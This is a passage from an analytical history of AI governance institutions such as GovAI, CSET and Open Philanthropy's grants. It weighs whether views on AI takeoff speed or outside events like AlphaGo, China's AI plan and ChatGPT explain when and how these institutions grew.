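Much of the thinking also happened in private. Karnofsky wrote that his view of timelines came from "a large number of undocumented conversations". By the time of his post on the philanthropic opportunity, the foundation had spoken in confidence to 25 AI researchers about its plans. Dafoe said in a 2017 talk that a lot of thinking about AI strategy was "not public yet". Someone may well have argued in one of these conversations that gradual takeoff made governance worth funding.

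People also tend not to write down what everyone around them assumes. Karnofsky asked institutions to look for warning signs, so he almost certainly thought there was a reasonable chance of having some warning. He may have held a mild form of gradualism all along without considering it worth stating. That belief could have been necessary for his interest in governance, but it would explain when the funding began only if he acquired it around 2015, and it does not appear in his own list of the views he changed that year.

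The largest grant, $55 million to CSET, has the least documentation. Karnofsky and Dafoe both described at length how they came to work on AI, within about two years of the events. Nobody published a similar account of the decision to fund CSET, and the foundation let CSET's staff review its explanation before publication. Internal memos from the months before January 2019 would be much better evidence, because whoever wrote them would have been trying to persuade colleagues to make the grant and would have had no reason to omit an argument those colleagues found convincing.

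## What else drew attention to AI policy in those years?

Between 2016 and 2019, an AI program beat the world's best Go players, the American and Chinese governments published plans for AI, Congress created a commission on AI, and companies and public bodies issued dozens of statements of ethical principles. Most of the people responsible had expressed no view on AI takeoff. If policy bodies of every kind grew during the same period, something more general than beliefs about takeoff probably drove much of the growth.

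### Deep learning and AlphaGo

Scholars had discussed the social effects of AI for decades without attracting much attention. The journal *AI & Society* began in 1987 and *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 1992. Brundage (2019), in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suspected that these efforts lost momentum because few people considered the subject urgent.

Brundage dates the change to about 2012, when deep learning took off. This method trains networks made of many layers of simple connected units, and it soon rivalled people at recognising images and speech and at translating. On one well-known image recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with 5% for people, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Discussion of governance grew over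 the same years, and the people Brundage and a colleague interviewed agreed that progress in AI was part of the reason. Brundage worked at FHI and then OpenAI, so he was well informed about these events but also took part in some of them.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, as Asia Society recounts. The New York Times had been covering AI more often since about 2010, so attention was already rising before the match. The match prompted Dafoe to start his group at Yale. It explains when he started much better than what he chose to study, because millions of other people followed it and did not start research groups.

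### The White House report

In May 2016 the White House set up a subcommittee on AI. Officials held five public workshops, asked for written comments and received 161. The Future of Life Institute reported that many speakers at the early events, especially the first, wanted to put short-term concerns ahead of artificial general intelligence.

The National Science and Technology Council took the same view in its report of 12 October 2016. It thought that AI with general abilities comparable to a person's was very unlikely within 20 years. Five months earlier, Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. The estimates concern different things, because transformative AI need not be general, but they led to opposite priorities. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

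The council argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI, which took the fears very seriously, still called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The council's argument works fairly well for the regulation of driverless cars or drones, the examples it discussed at most length. It works less well for the questions in Dafoe's later agenda, such as how rival countries could verify a treaty on AI, because fixing the problems of 2016 didn't require answering them.

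The council also briefly considered takeoff in a footnote. It doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely or even possible, and called it plausible that machine intelligence would keep increasing gradually after passing the human level. American officials therefore had gradual takeoff in mind in 2016 and still gave superintelligence a low priority. This is good evidence that believing in gradual takeoff was not enough to make people want to govern transformative AI. This belief may matter more to people who already expect advanced AI fairly soon, which these officials did not.

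### China's plan

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The translation in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives targets for three dates:

| Year | China's intended position | Core AI industry, more than | Related industries, more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
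| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

A popular account traces the plan to AlphaGo's defeat of China's Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, in May 2017. Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of the match. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) repeated a New York Times description of the defeat as China's "Sputnik moment". The investor Kai-Fu Lee notes in his book *AI Superpowers* that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game.

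Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have been the main cause of the plan. The State Council completed its text on 8 July, six weeks after the match, and a plan covering industry, education, defence and law must have been in preparation for much longer. It also built on earlier measures, including a three-year AI programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the plan to China's economic strategy of the time, which sought new sources of growth and included the industrial policy Made in China 2025. Lee Sedol's defeat the year before could have influenced the drafting, and Ke Jie's may have made officials more willing to announce such ambitious goals.

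The State Council said it wanted AI to drive economic growth, improve public services and help maintain social stability. It also noted that the major developed countries were treating AI as a matter of national strategy and issuing plans for it, as the White House had done nine months earlier. The council admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, the last of which CSET later studied in detail.

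The plan mainly aimed to speed up AI development, but it also added to the demand for rules. The State Council wanted initial ethical norms and some regulations by 2020, followed by a first set of laws and the ability to assess AI's security by 2025. It wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

### The American commission

Congress responded to the rivalry in August 2018 by creating the NSCAI, the commission on which Matheny served, in the annual defence act. The act set aside $10 million for the commission in fiscal 2019 (Edwards, 2018, *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*). Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET, made about five months after the act, averaged close to that amount per year.

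The commission's 15 members first met on 11 March 2019, according to a press release in a court filing by the privacy group EPIC (2020). That was less than two weeks after Georgetown announced CSET. By the time the commission finished, it had about 44 staff, not counting interns, judging by NSCAI's *Staff List*. It thanked outside contributors including Jeffrey Ding, Dafoe's co-author.

Congress asked NSCAI to examine competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, international cooperation, the risks of military use, ethics and data, according to the commission's *Final Report*. Members could work on any of these topics without having a view on AI takeoff. The report, which the commission approved in March 2021, called for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) described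 the recommendations as a way to ensure American superiority.

Congress had already decided that it needed advice on AI and national security when Open Philanthropy made its grant to CSET in January 2019. This supports Matheny's claim that officials wanted more analysis than was available, and it makes rivalry with China a strong candidate for why CSET found such a ready audience. That rivalry explains GovAI much less well, because Dafoe's group began more than a year before China's plan and about two years before the commission.

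### The wave of ethics principles

Companies, governments and charities were also publishing guidelines for building and using AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 such documents, 88% of which appeared after 2016. Private companies produced 19 and government agencies 18. The most common principle was transparency, in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness, in 68.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) and found that 129 dated from 2017 to 2019, with 61 from 2018 alone. The peak may be slightly exaggerated, because they relied heavily on an inventory that the group AlgorithmWatch launched in April 2019, and later documents had less time to enter it. They also read only a few European languages, which probably explains why they found just 11 documents from China. Laws came more slowly than principles. Only 4.5%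 of the documents proposed legally binding rules, though the countries covered by the AI Index passed 18 AI-related bills into law in 2021, up from 1 in 2016.

Corrêa and colleagues mention the success of deep learning, an AI's victory at Go and a series of scandals as possible causes. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. None of these cases involved anything close to transformative AI.

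The documents' content also suggests that present-day harms drew attention to AI policy. Corrêa and colleagues classified 47% of the documents as concerned only with short-term problems, 52% with both short-term and long-term problems, and about 2% only with long-term ones. They counted job losses, environmental damage and outdated schools as long-term problems alongside existential risk, so a document could be in the 52% without mentioning superintelligence.

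The ethics wave partly overlapped with the research at Oxford. The 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected include the 2018 report on malicious use, which FHI helped to lead, OpenAI's charter, and a set of principles from the Future of Life Institute. People worried about advanced AI joined the wave and perhaps made it larger. But the wave came too late to have prompted Dafoe's work, since at most about ten of the 84 documents had appeared by the end of 2016.

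### Institutes with other concerns

Several new bodies of the period make a useful comparison with GovAI and CSET, because nothing in their stated purposes depended on takeoff.

Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. DeepMind (2016) said the partners hoped to improve public understanding and work out best practices on ethical questions. By 2019 it had more than 100 member organisations, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*.

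Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google launched the AI Now Institute at New York University on 15 November 2017. It grew out of a symposium they had organised with the White House in July 2016. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* lists civil rights, bias, labour, and safety and infrastructure as its subjects, and names six of the university's schools as partners. Crawford was worried about algorithms in criminal courts, schools and insurance. People were already using these systems, so the case for studying them did not depend on the speed of any later AI takeoff.

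The European Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group in June 2018, and the group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019. Stanford opened its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence on 18 March 2019, a week after the American commission first met.

| Body | Start | Size at or near the start | Later size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partnership on AI | September 2016 | 5 companies, counting Google and DeepMind as one | More than 100 partners by 2019 |
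| AI Now | Symposium in 2016, institute in November 2017 | 2 founders, with six partner schools | No comparable figure |
| European expert group | June 2018 | 52 members | A temporary group |
| NSCAI | August 2018, first meeting in March 2019 | 15 commissioners | About 44 staff by 2021 |
| Stanford's institute | March 2019 | Faculty from across the university | No comparable figure |
| GovAI | Yale group in 2016, centre in 2018 | 5 core researchers in 2018 | 9 core researchers in 2020 |
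| CSET | January 2019 | Matheny and a small founding team | More than 50 full-time staff by August 2021 |

The Partnership on AI, the symposium that led to AI Now, and Dafoe's group all date from 2016. CSET, Stanford's institute, and the American commission began their public work within three weeks of each other in 2019.

Growth rates are harder to compare, because a company can join a partnership by signing a form, while a research centre has to find and pay each new employee. CSET and the commission are the most comparable, as both hired around 50 people in their first two or three years. GovAI grew more slowly than either. Money was available to the others too. *AI Now Institute*, an entry in the online directory Civic Tech Field Guide, records a $1.5 million grant to AI Now from the philanthropic organisation Luminate in 2017. The entry lists the grant twice, perhaps by mistake. Even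 counted once, it exceeds the total of GovAI's first four known grants, which ran until May 2020.

So the bodies whose founders worried about transformative AI did not clearly start earlier or grow faster than the rest, as one would expect if rapid progress in AI had created opportunities for anyone with a plan for an institute. But the comparison includes only well-known bodies that succeeded. A fairer test would also count the proposals that failed to find money, and those left few public records.

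### What general interest does not explain

Someone who favours the takeoff explanation can accept all of this and agree that general interest in AI can explain why universities opened policy institutes. But they can reply that it cannot explain why some of those institutes studied transformative AI and extreme risks when the White House, AI Now and nearly all statements of ethical principles concentrated on other problems.

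This reply is largely right about GovAI. In *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), Dafoe told an audience at Stanford that leaders of governments and companies were asking for guidance on AI and that scholarly attention remained "negligible". He said this in January 2018, two months after AI Now's launch and in the middle of the ethics wave. Gershgorn (2017), in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger than code*, had just made nearly the same complaint about research on algorithms that discriminate against women and minorities. Both could be right, because Dafoe was describing a different subject, AI with superhuman abilities in strategic areas, which he said experts expected within four decades.

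The founders therefore needed some additional reason to choose this subject. The reasons Dafoe gave at Stanford were the size of the consequences, a possible deadline and the chance of "radical surprise breakthroughs", the last of which is closer to a fast takeoff than a gradual one. He and the White House officials saw the same progress in AI but disagreed about how soon it might lead to something far more powerful, and so about how much attention that possibility deserved. The reply shows that outside events were not the whole cause, but it does not show that the rest of the cause was a belief in gradual takeoff.

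The two subjects also overlapped more than the reply suggests. *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review, treats the governance of advanced AI as a separate field but includes research on present systems, even by people with no particular concern about future ones. Dafoe's slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, list privacy, fairness, unemployment, tax law and autonomous weapons as political challenges from near-term AI, then cover structural risks and proposals for sharing the profits of transformative AI. When officials and journalists took an interest in the near-term problems, a centre mainly concerned with the others could gain readers, staff and invitations.

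The reply is weaker for CSET, because much of its work was on China's industry, skilled immigration and the supply of chips, which any well-funded Washington think tank would probably have covered in response to the events of 2017 and 2018.

### What specialists knew about language models

Specialists had been following language models for years before ChatGPT made them famous in November 2022. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a piece of text. To do this well across millions of web pages, it has to learn some grammar, facts and writing styles, and people can then use it for many tasks that nobody trained it to do.

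OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It could write passages that readers often found credible, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce disinformation. The company therefore released the model in stages: a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) in November. The delay gave researchers time to study misuse and detection methods.

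According to Brundage, who worked on the release, it affected other developers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built a similar model, GROVER, and also released it in stages. Salesforce gave a long defense of its decision to publish its model CTRL, instead of treating openness as the default. OpenAI began to recommend that developers tell each other before releasing such systems. These changes in professional norms were AI governance in the broad sense, and they happened almost four years before ChatGPT.

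The GPT-2 paper also showed that larger versions performed fairly consistently better. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers measured this pattern much more precisely. They studied a model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text more accurately, and found that it falls by a predictable amount as the model grows:

loss ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.076

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported that, given enough data and training, a model with ten times as many parameters has about 16% lower loss (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84). It reported similar curves for the amount of data and computing power. A company could therefore estimate in advance how much its next, more expensive model would improve.

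In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. By the same formula, an increase of that size lowers the loss by about 30%. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without further training. OpenAI gave selected developers access that summer, so people in the field had about two and a half years to think about GPT-3 before ChatGPT came out.

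These results had no obvious implication for takeoff speed. The smooth curves suggested that progress would be gradual and predictable, but nobody knew which new abilities a given reduction in loss would bring, so steady improvement in prediction could still produce surprises. The implication for timelines was simpler. If developers could get better systems just by spending more, they might not need to wait for new ideas, and advanced AI could arrive sooner.

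Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to hear about all this. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board, and Dario Amodei, an early adviser to the foundation, was one of the researchers behind both the scaling results and GPT-3. Public inattention to language models up to 2021 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the main funder had noticed them.

The dates make it unlikely that the announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-3 prompted Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and GovAI. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Karnofsky might have heard about the model earlier through OpenAI's board, but nothing in the foundation's explanation of the grant suggests it played a part. Open Philanthropy made a grant to GovAI in May 2020, the same month GPT-3 came out, and must have started considering the grant earlier.

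The grants of 2021 could have been a response, but Murdick attributed CSET's new money to its track record, and the original award was due to run out within a few years anyway. None of that year's smaller governance grants was specifically for language models. Still, a funder who had privately concluded that AI would arrive sooner might have made the same grants, so the evidence does not rule out an effect.

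There is better evidence that GPT-3 changed what researchers studied. In May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT's release, a CSET team that included Ben Buchanan and Andrew Lohn published tests of how well GPT-3 could write disinformation. They found that it could help a human operator produce misleading messages.

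## What changed after ChatGPT?

OpenAI built ChatGPT on a descendant of GPT-3, so specialists who had spent two years with that model learned fairly little from it, while the public learned a great deal. More than a million people signed up within five days of its release on 30 November 2022. Within a year, Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, and the first governments had announced institutes to test advanced models.

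Not all of the older governance institutes grew as a result. GovAI is now much larger, but CSET has about as many staff in 2026 as it had in 2021.

### Staff and researchers

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI researchers | 9 (2020) | 11 (start of 2025), 17 (end of 2025) |
| Applications for GovAI fellowships | Over 250 (2019) | 9,700 (2024), 18,000 (2025) |
| CSET full-time staff | 53 (around the start of 2022) | 63 (2023), about 49 (July 2026) |
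| People in non-technical AI safety work | About 100 (2022) | About 500 (2025) |
| Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" | 45 (2022) | Over 300 (2025) |
| State AI safety institutes | None | First two announced in November 2023 |

The recent GovAI figures come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The 2020 figure is for "core researchers", which may be a narrower category. If the counts are comparable, the research team grew by only two people between 2020 and the start of 2025, even though that period includes ChatGPT's release and the two years after it. The team then grew by more than half during 2025. GovAI's full-time staff, including visitors and administrators, rose from about 30 to 40 that year. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice its 2024 spending and about three times what Open Philanthropy had given Dafoe's groups in the five years to July 2022.

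Applications rose much faster than the number of places. GovAI accepted about 2% of fellowship applicants in 2019 and under 0.5% in 2025, when it took 81 or 74 fellows (the report gives both numbers). The 70-fold rise in applications probably overstates the growth in serious candidates, because people can apply to many programmes with little effort. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, so the programme does supply the field with staff. GovAI now finds that the field urgently needs people for operations, communications and management. In 2017, Flynn had already complained about a shortage of managers and administrators at FHI.

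CSET grew mostly before ChatGPT. It had two employees in December 2018 and, by CSET's own count, 53 full-time staff about three years later. CSET's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) gives 63. In July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* page listed 56 people, including seven non-resident fellows or affiliates. The remaining 49 may include part-time staff, so the number of full-time staff has fallen by at least the ten or so that CSET added after ChatGPT.

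The estimate for the wider field comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts policy, governance and advocacy as non-technical work. It lists 49 organisations and guesses each one's number of full-time workers from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. The earlier figure of 100 comes from the same author's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* and is at least as rough. For example, the author counted the 21 fellows of one Cambridge centre as five people because many also worked elsewhere.

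Part of the apparent fivefold increase probably comes from counting more organisations. The newer analysis estimates that the non-technical field has grown by about 30% a year. At that rate, a field that reached 500 people would have had about 230 in 2022, more than twice the original estimate.

The newer analysis shows growth speeding up around 2023, which seems to fit ChatGPT's release, but it assumes that each organisation was always as large as it was in 2025. The total can therefore rise only when someone founds a new organisation. The acceleration is evidence that people founded more organisations around 2023, but it can't show whether existing ones grew faster. The assumption also makes the totals for the early years too high. One reader who was around in 2015 thought at most 30 researchers were working on extreme AI risks then, while the analysis estimates about 50 technical ones.

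### Grants

Grants for governance are harder to compare, because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a separate total for them. Open Philanthropy awarded roughly $43 million to $51 million for governance in 2021. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover technical safety, security and field-building, and it's unclear how much of the governance work they include. If governance made up 5% of the 2026 total, it would match the foundation's governance spending in 2021.

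*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) claims that governance "exploded after ChatGPT" and reports that funding for governance alone grew 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. This result depends heavily on the years chosen. Open Philanthropy alone awarded at least $49.5 million for governance in 2019 and about $43 million or more in 2021, mostly to CSET. Both amounts are more than twice the 2023 figure, so a comparison starting in 2019 would show a fall. The two datasets don't count the same things, and the 2018 figure is also below Open Philanthropy's lower bound of $1.14 million for that year, but the 46-fold rise is still poor evidence of ChatGPT's effect.

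There is better evidence that the typical grant has grown. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, an open call for AI governance projects with a January 2026 deadline, offered grants typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. In 2020, at least half of the foundation's main governance grants were for less than $120,000 each. Muehlhauser had struggled to find suitable projects, and the foundation apparently still wants more, since it started Project Tailwind in 2026 to encourage ambitious new ones.

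ChatGPT brought few new large donors to AI safety. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been involved for a long time. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the roughly $566 million that the listed funders gave in 2025, or about 72%, in the version published by the funding platform Manifund (2026). The bulletin's notes explain that the $409 million covers public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, which is probably why it differs from Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025, but the bulletin projected that it would give $250 million in 2026. The field therefore still depended on one large funder three years after ChatGPT's release.

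### Events that ChatGPT can and cannot explain

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 December 2022 | Katja Grace publishes an essay in favour of considering a slowdown in AI |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much stronger model |
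| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause |
| 24 April 2023 | Britain announces a £100 million taskforce on large AI models |
| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |
| November 2024 | A network of AI safety institutes with ten members, including the EU, meets in San Francisco |

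The export controls and the proposal for the AI Act predate ChatGPT, so it could not have caused them. European governments had also begun to draft provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released, though they added much more detailed requirements for the most capable models afterwards.

The British taskforce is more likely to have been an effect of ChatGPT. The government announced it less than five months after ChatGPT came out and named ChatGPT as an example of the technology. At the Bletchley summit, Britain turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own. GovAI describes the summit as the first major meeting of governments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. No government had created an institute of this kind in the six years after AlphaGo's victory, so the timing is fairly strong evidence that public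 experience with chatbots mattered.

It's harder to say how much of this depended on ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a stronger model, in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. GPT-4 would probably have attracted similar attention in 2023 without ChatGPT. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the open letter asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. So ChatGPT may have brought the public reaction forward by only a few months.

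Specialists had also been discussing proposals to slow down AI before ChatGPT. Grace had worked on AI forecasting for years, and her essay appeared only three weeks after ChatGPT, so she had probably started thinking about it beforehand. The new public interest gave such proposals an audience outside this small community.

Officials' demand for advice was also already growing. CSET gave its 200th briefing to policymakers in May 2020, an average of about 13 a month since its launch. In 2023 it gave more than 300, or at least 25 a month. Its staff testified at about a dozen congressional hearings in its first three years and, by its own count, eight times in 2023 alone. Not all of this testimony was about AI. In July 2023 a CSET researcher testified about how illicit IT work raises money for North Korea, a subject that would have interested Congress without ChatGPT. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*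 also describes demand for the centre's work as greater than ever, although GovAI was raising money and so had a reason to emphasise this.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. Ten years earlier, the White House had concluded that concerns about superintelligence should hardly affect policy.

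### People who moved into companies and government

The two founders had already moved on to other jobs when ChatGPT appeared. Dafoe joined DeepMind in 2021 and is now its Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, according to the Oxford Martin School. Matheny went directly from the White House to RAND, a much older and larger institution, and became its president in July 2022. Open Philanthropy, which had funded him before, later gave RAND $5 million to spend at his discretion. By early 2022, 19 former CSET staff and students had also gone into public service.

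These moves put people in useful positions before the sudden demand for advice. In May 2024, Dafoe was one of three people who signed DeepMind's announcement of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for detecting and responding to dangerous abilities in its models. A founder of the field had helped write the sort of internal rules that Muehlhauser had counted as governance.

Jade Leung, an early GovAI researcher, went to OpenAI and then to Britain's institute, where she became chief technology officer. She also advises the prime minister on AI. Leung was an author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims, and her institute now tests companies' models. At least one person who had worked on the idea was therefore there to help carry it out, though this does not prove that the report led to the testing. Any government worried about AI might have had the same idea.

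AI governance researchers also worked on the European Union's Code of Practice, which describes how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. GovAI's Markus Anderljung served as a vice-chair for the part on systemic risk, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Christoph Winter, who directs a newer institute, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gave legal advice on the code, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*. LawAI grew from 20 to 28 staff during the year. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, thanked GovAI's Robert Trager and his team for advice on a series of meetings.

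Open Philanthropy had once hoped to oversee OpenAI through a board seat, but in November 2023 the board turned out to have much less power over the company than its legal authority suggested. Helen Toner of CSET had joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. She and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, but most of the company's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

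### Ideas that were ready

CSET's work on disinformation, including its 2021 tests of GPT-3, is a good example of earlier research that became useful. On 16 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, CSET researchers briefed the White House science office on how people might misuse language models for disinformation and how to reduce the risk. Murdick claimed that the 2021 study had given policymakers an 18-month head start, but he didn't name any official who had used that time to prepare.

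CSET also claims that its research on semiconductors laid part of the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. The claim has some basis, because Congress asked CSET for recommendations on an earlier version of the law. But many companies and officials also wanted the subsidies, and President Biden signed the act in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

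GovAI's research on "cooperative AI", which studies how AI systems and people can work together for mutual benefit, led to a $15 million foundation. GovAI counts this among its achievements, and Dafoe is a founder and trustee of the foundation. The idea clearly attracted money, but this is little evidence of whether governments used it.

An official who needed the text of a law in 2023 could find plenty of people who understood the problem but fewer finished drafts. The literature review *Advanced AI governance*, which appeared about a year after ChatGPT, lists proposals for licensing AI developers, pausing development, restricting the inputs to AI and creating international institutions. It finds that people had done more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting such proposals. This followed naturally from how the field had developed. Dafoe's 2018 agenda consisted mostly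 of questions, and Open Philanthropy had been unsure which policies would do more good than harm.

### The institutions in 2026

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, despite the public interest that followed ChatGPT. ChatGPT did not cause the institute's conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. Bostrom left the university. GovAI had become independent in 2021, which probably spared it the same restrictions.

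Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, saying the new name better reflected its work with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million of its grants to all causes that year, over twice as much as before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and ran its first fellowship in Washington that October. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, recalled a belief at the time of its founding that AI would probably transform the world "in the coming decades". He did not mention a sudden or gradual takeoff. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2014 essay on takeoff speeds, sits on GovAI's board with Toner.

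Much of GovAI's research now concerns decisions that companies and governments have to make soon. In one report, Luca Righetti estimated the harm that could result if AI made it easier for individuals to carry out biological attacks. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. In his model, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five experienced forecasters, reached similar central estimates but were very uncertain. Dafoe's agenda had asked how to measure dangerous abilities, while Righetti's report gives estimates that a company can compare with the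 cost of a particular safeguard.

Toner became CSET's interim director in September 2025 and has since become its executive director. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Google's charitable arm and Craig Falls as the year's largest donors, with more than $1 million each. Open Philanthropy, which once provided almost all of CSET's funding, is not listed under either of its names. The list covers only gifts made in 2025, so CSET may still have been spending earlier grants. Smaller donors include Danzig, whose warnings about technological superiority had helped motivate the first grant, and Nvidia, whose sales to China were restricted by the export controls.

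CSET still studies China and military technology. In 2025 its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military to find out which companies supplied it. That summer it also held a closed workshop on whether AI could automate AI research, the process most likely to produce a fast takeoff. Toner wrote that AI insiders were increasingly discussing the subject but policymakers mostly were not. GovAI plans to begin studying the effects of this automation in 2026.
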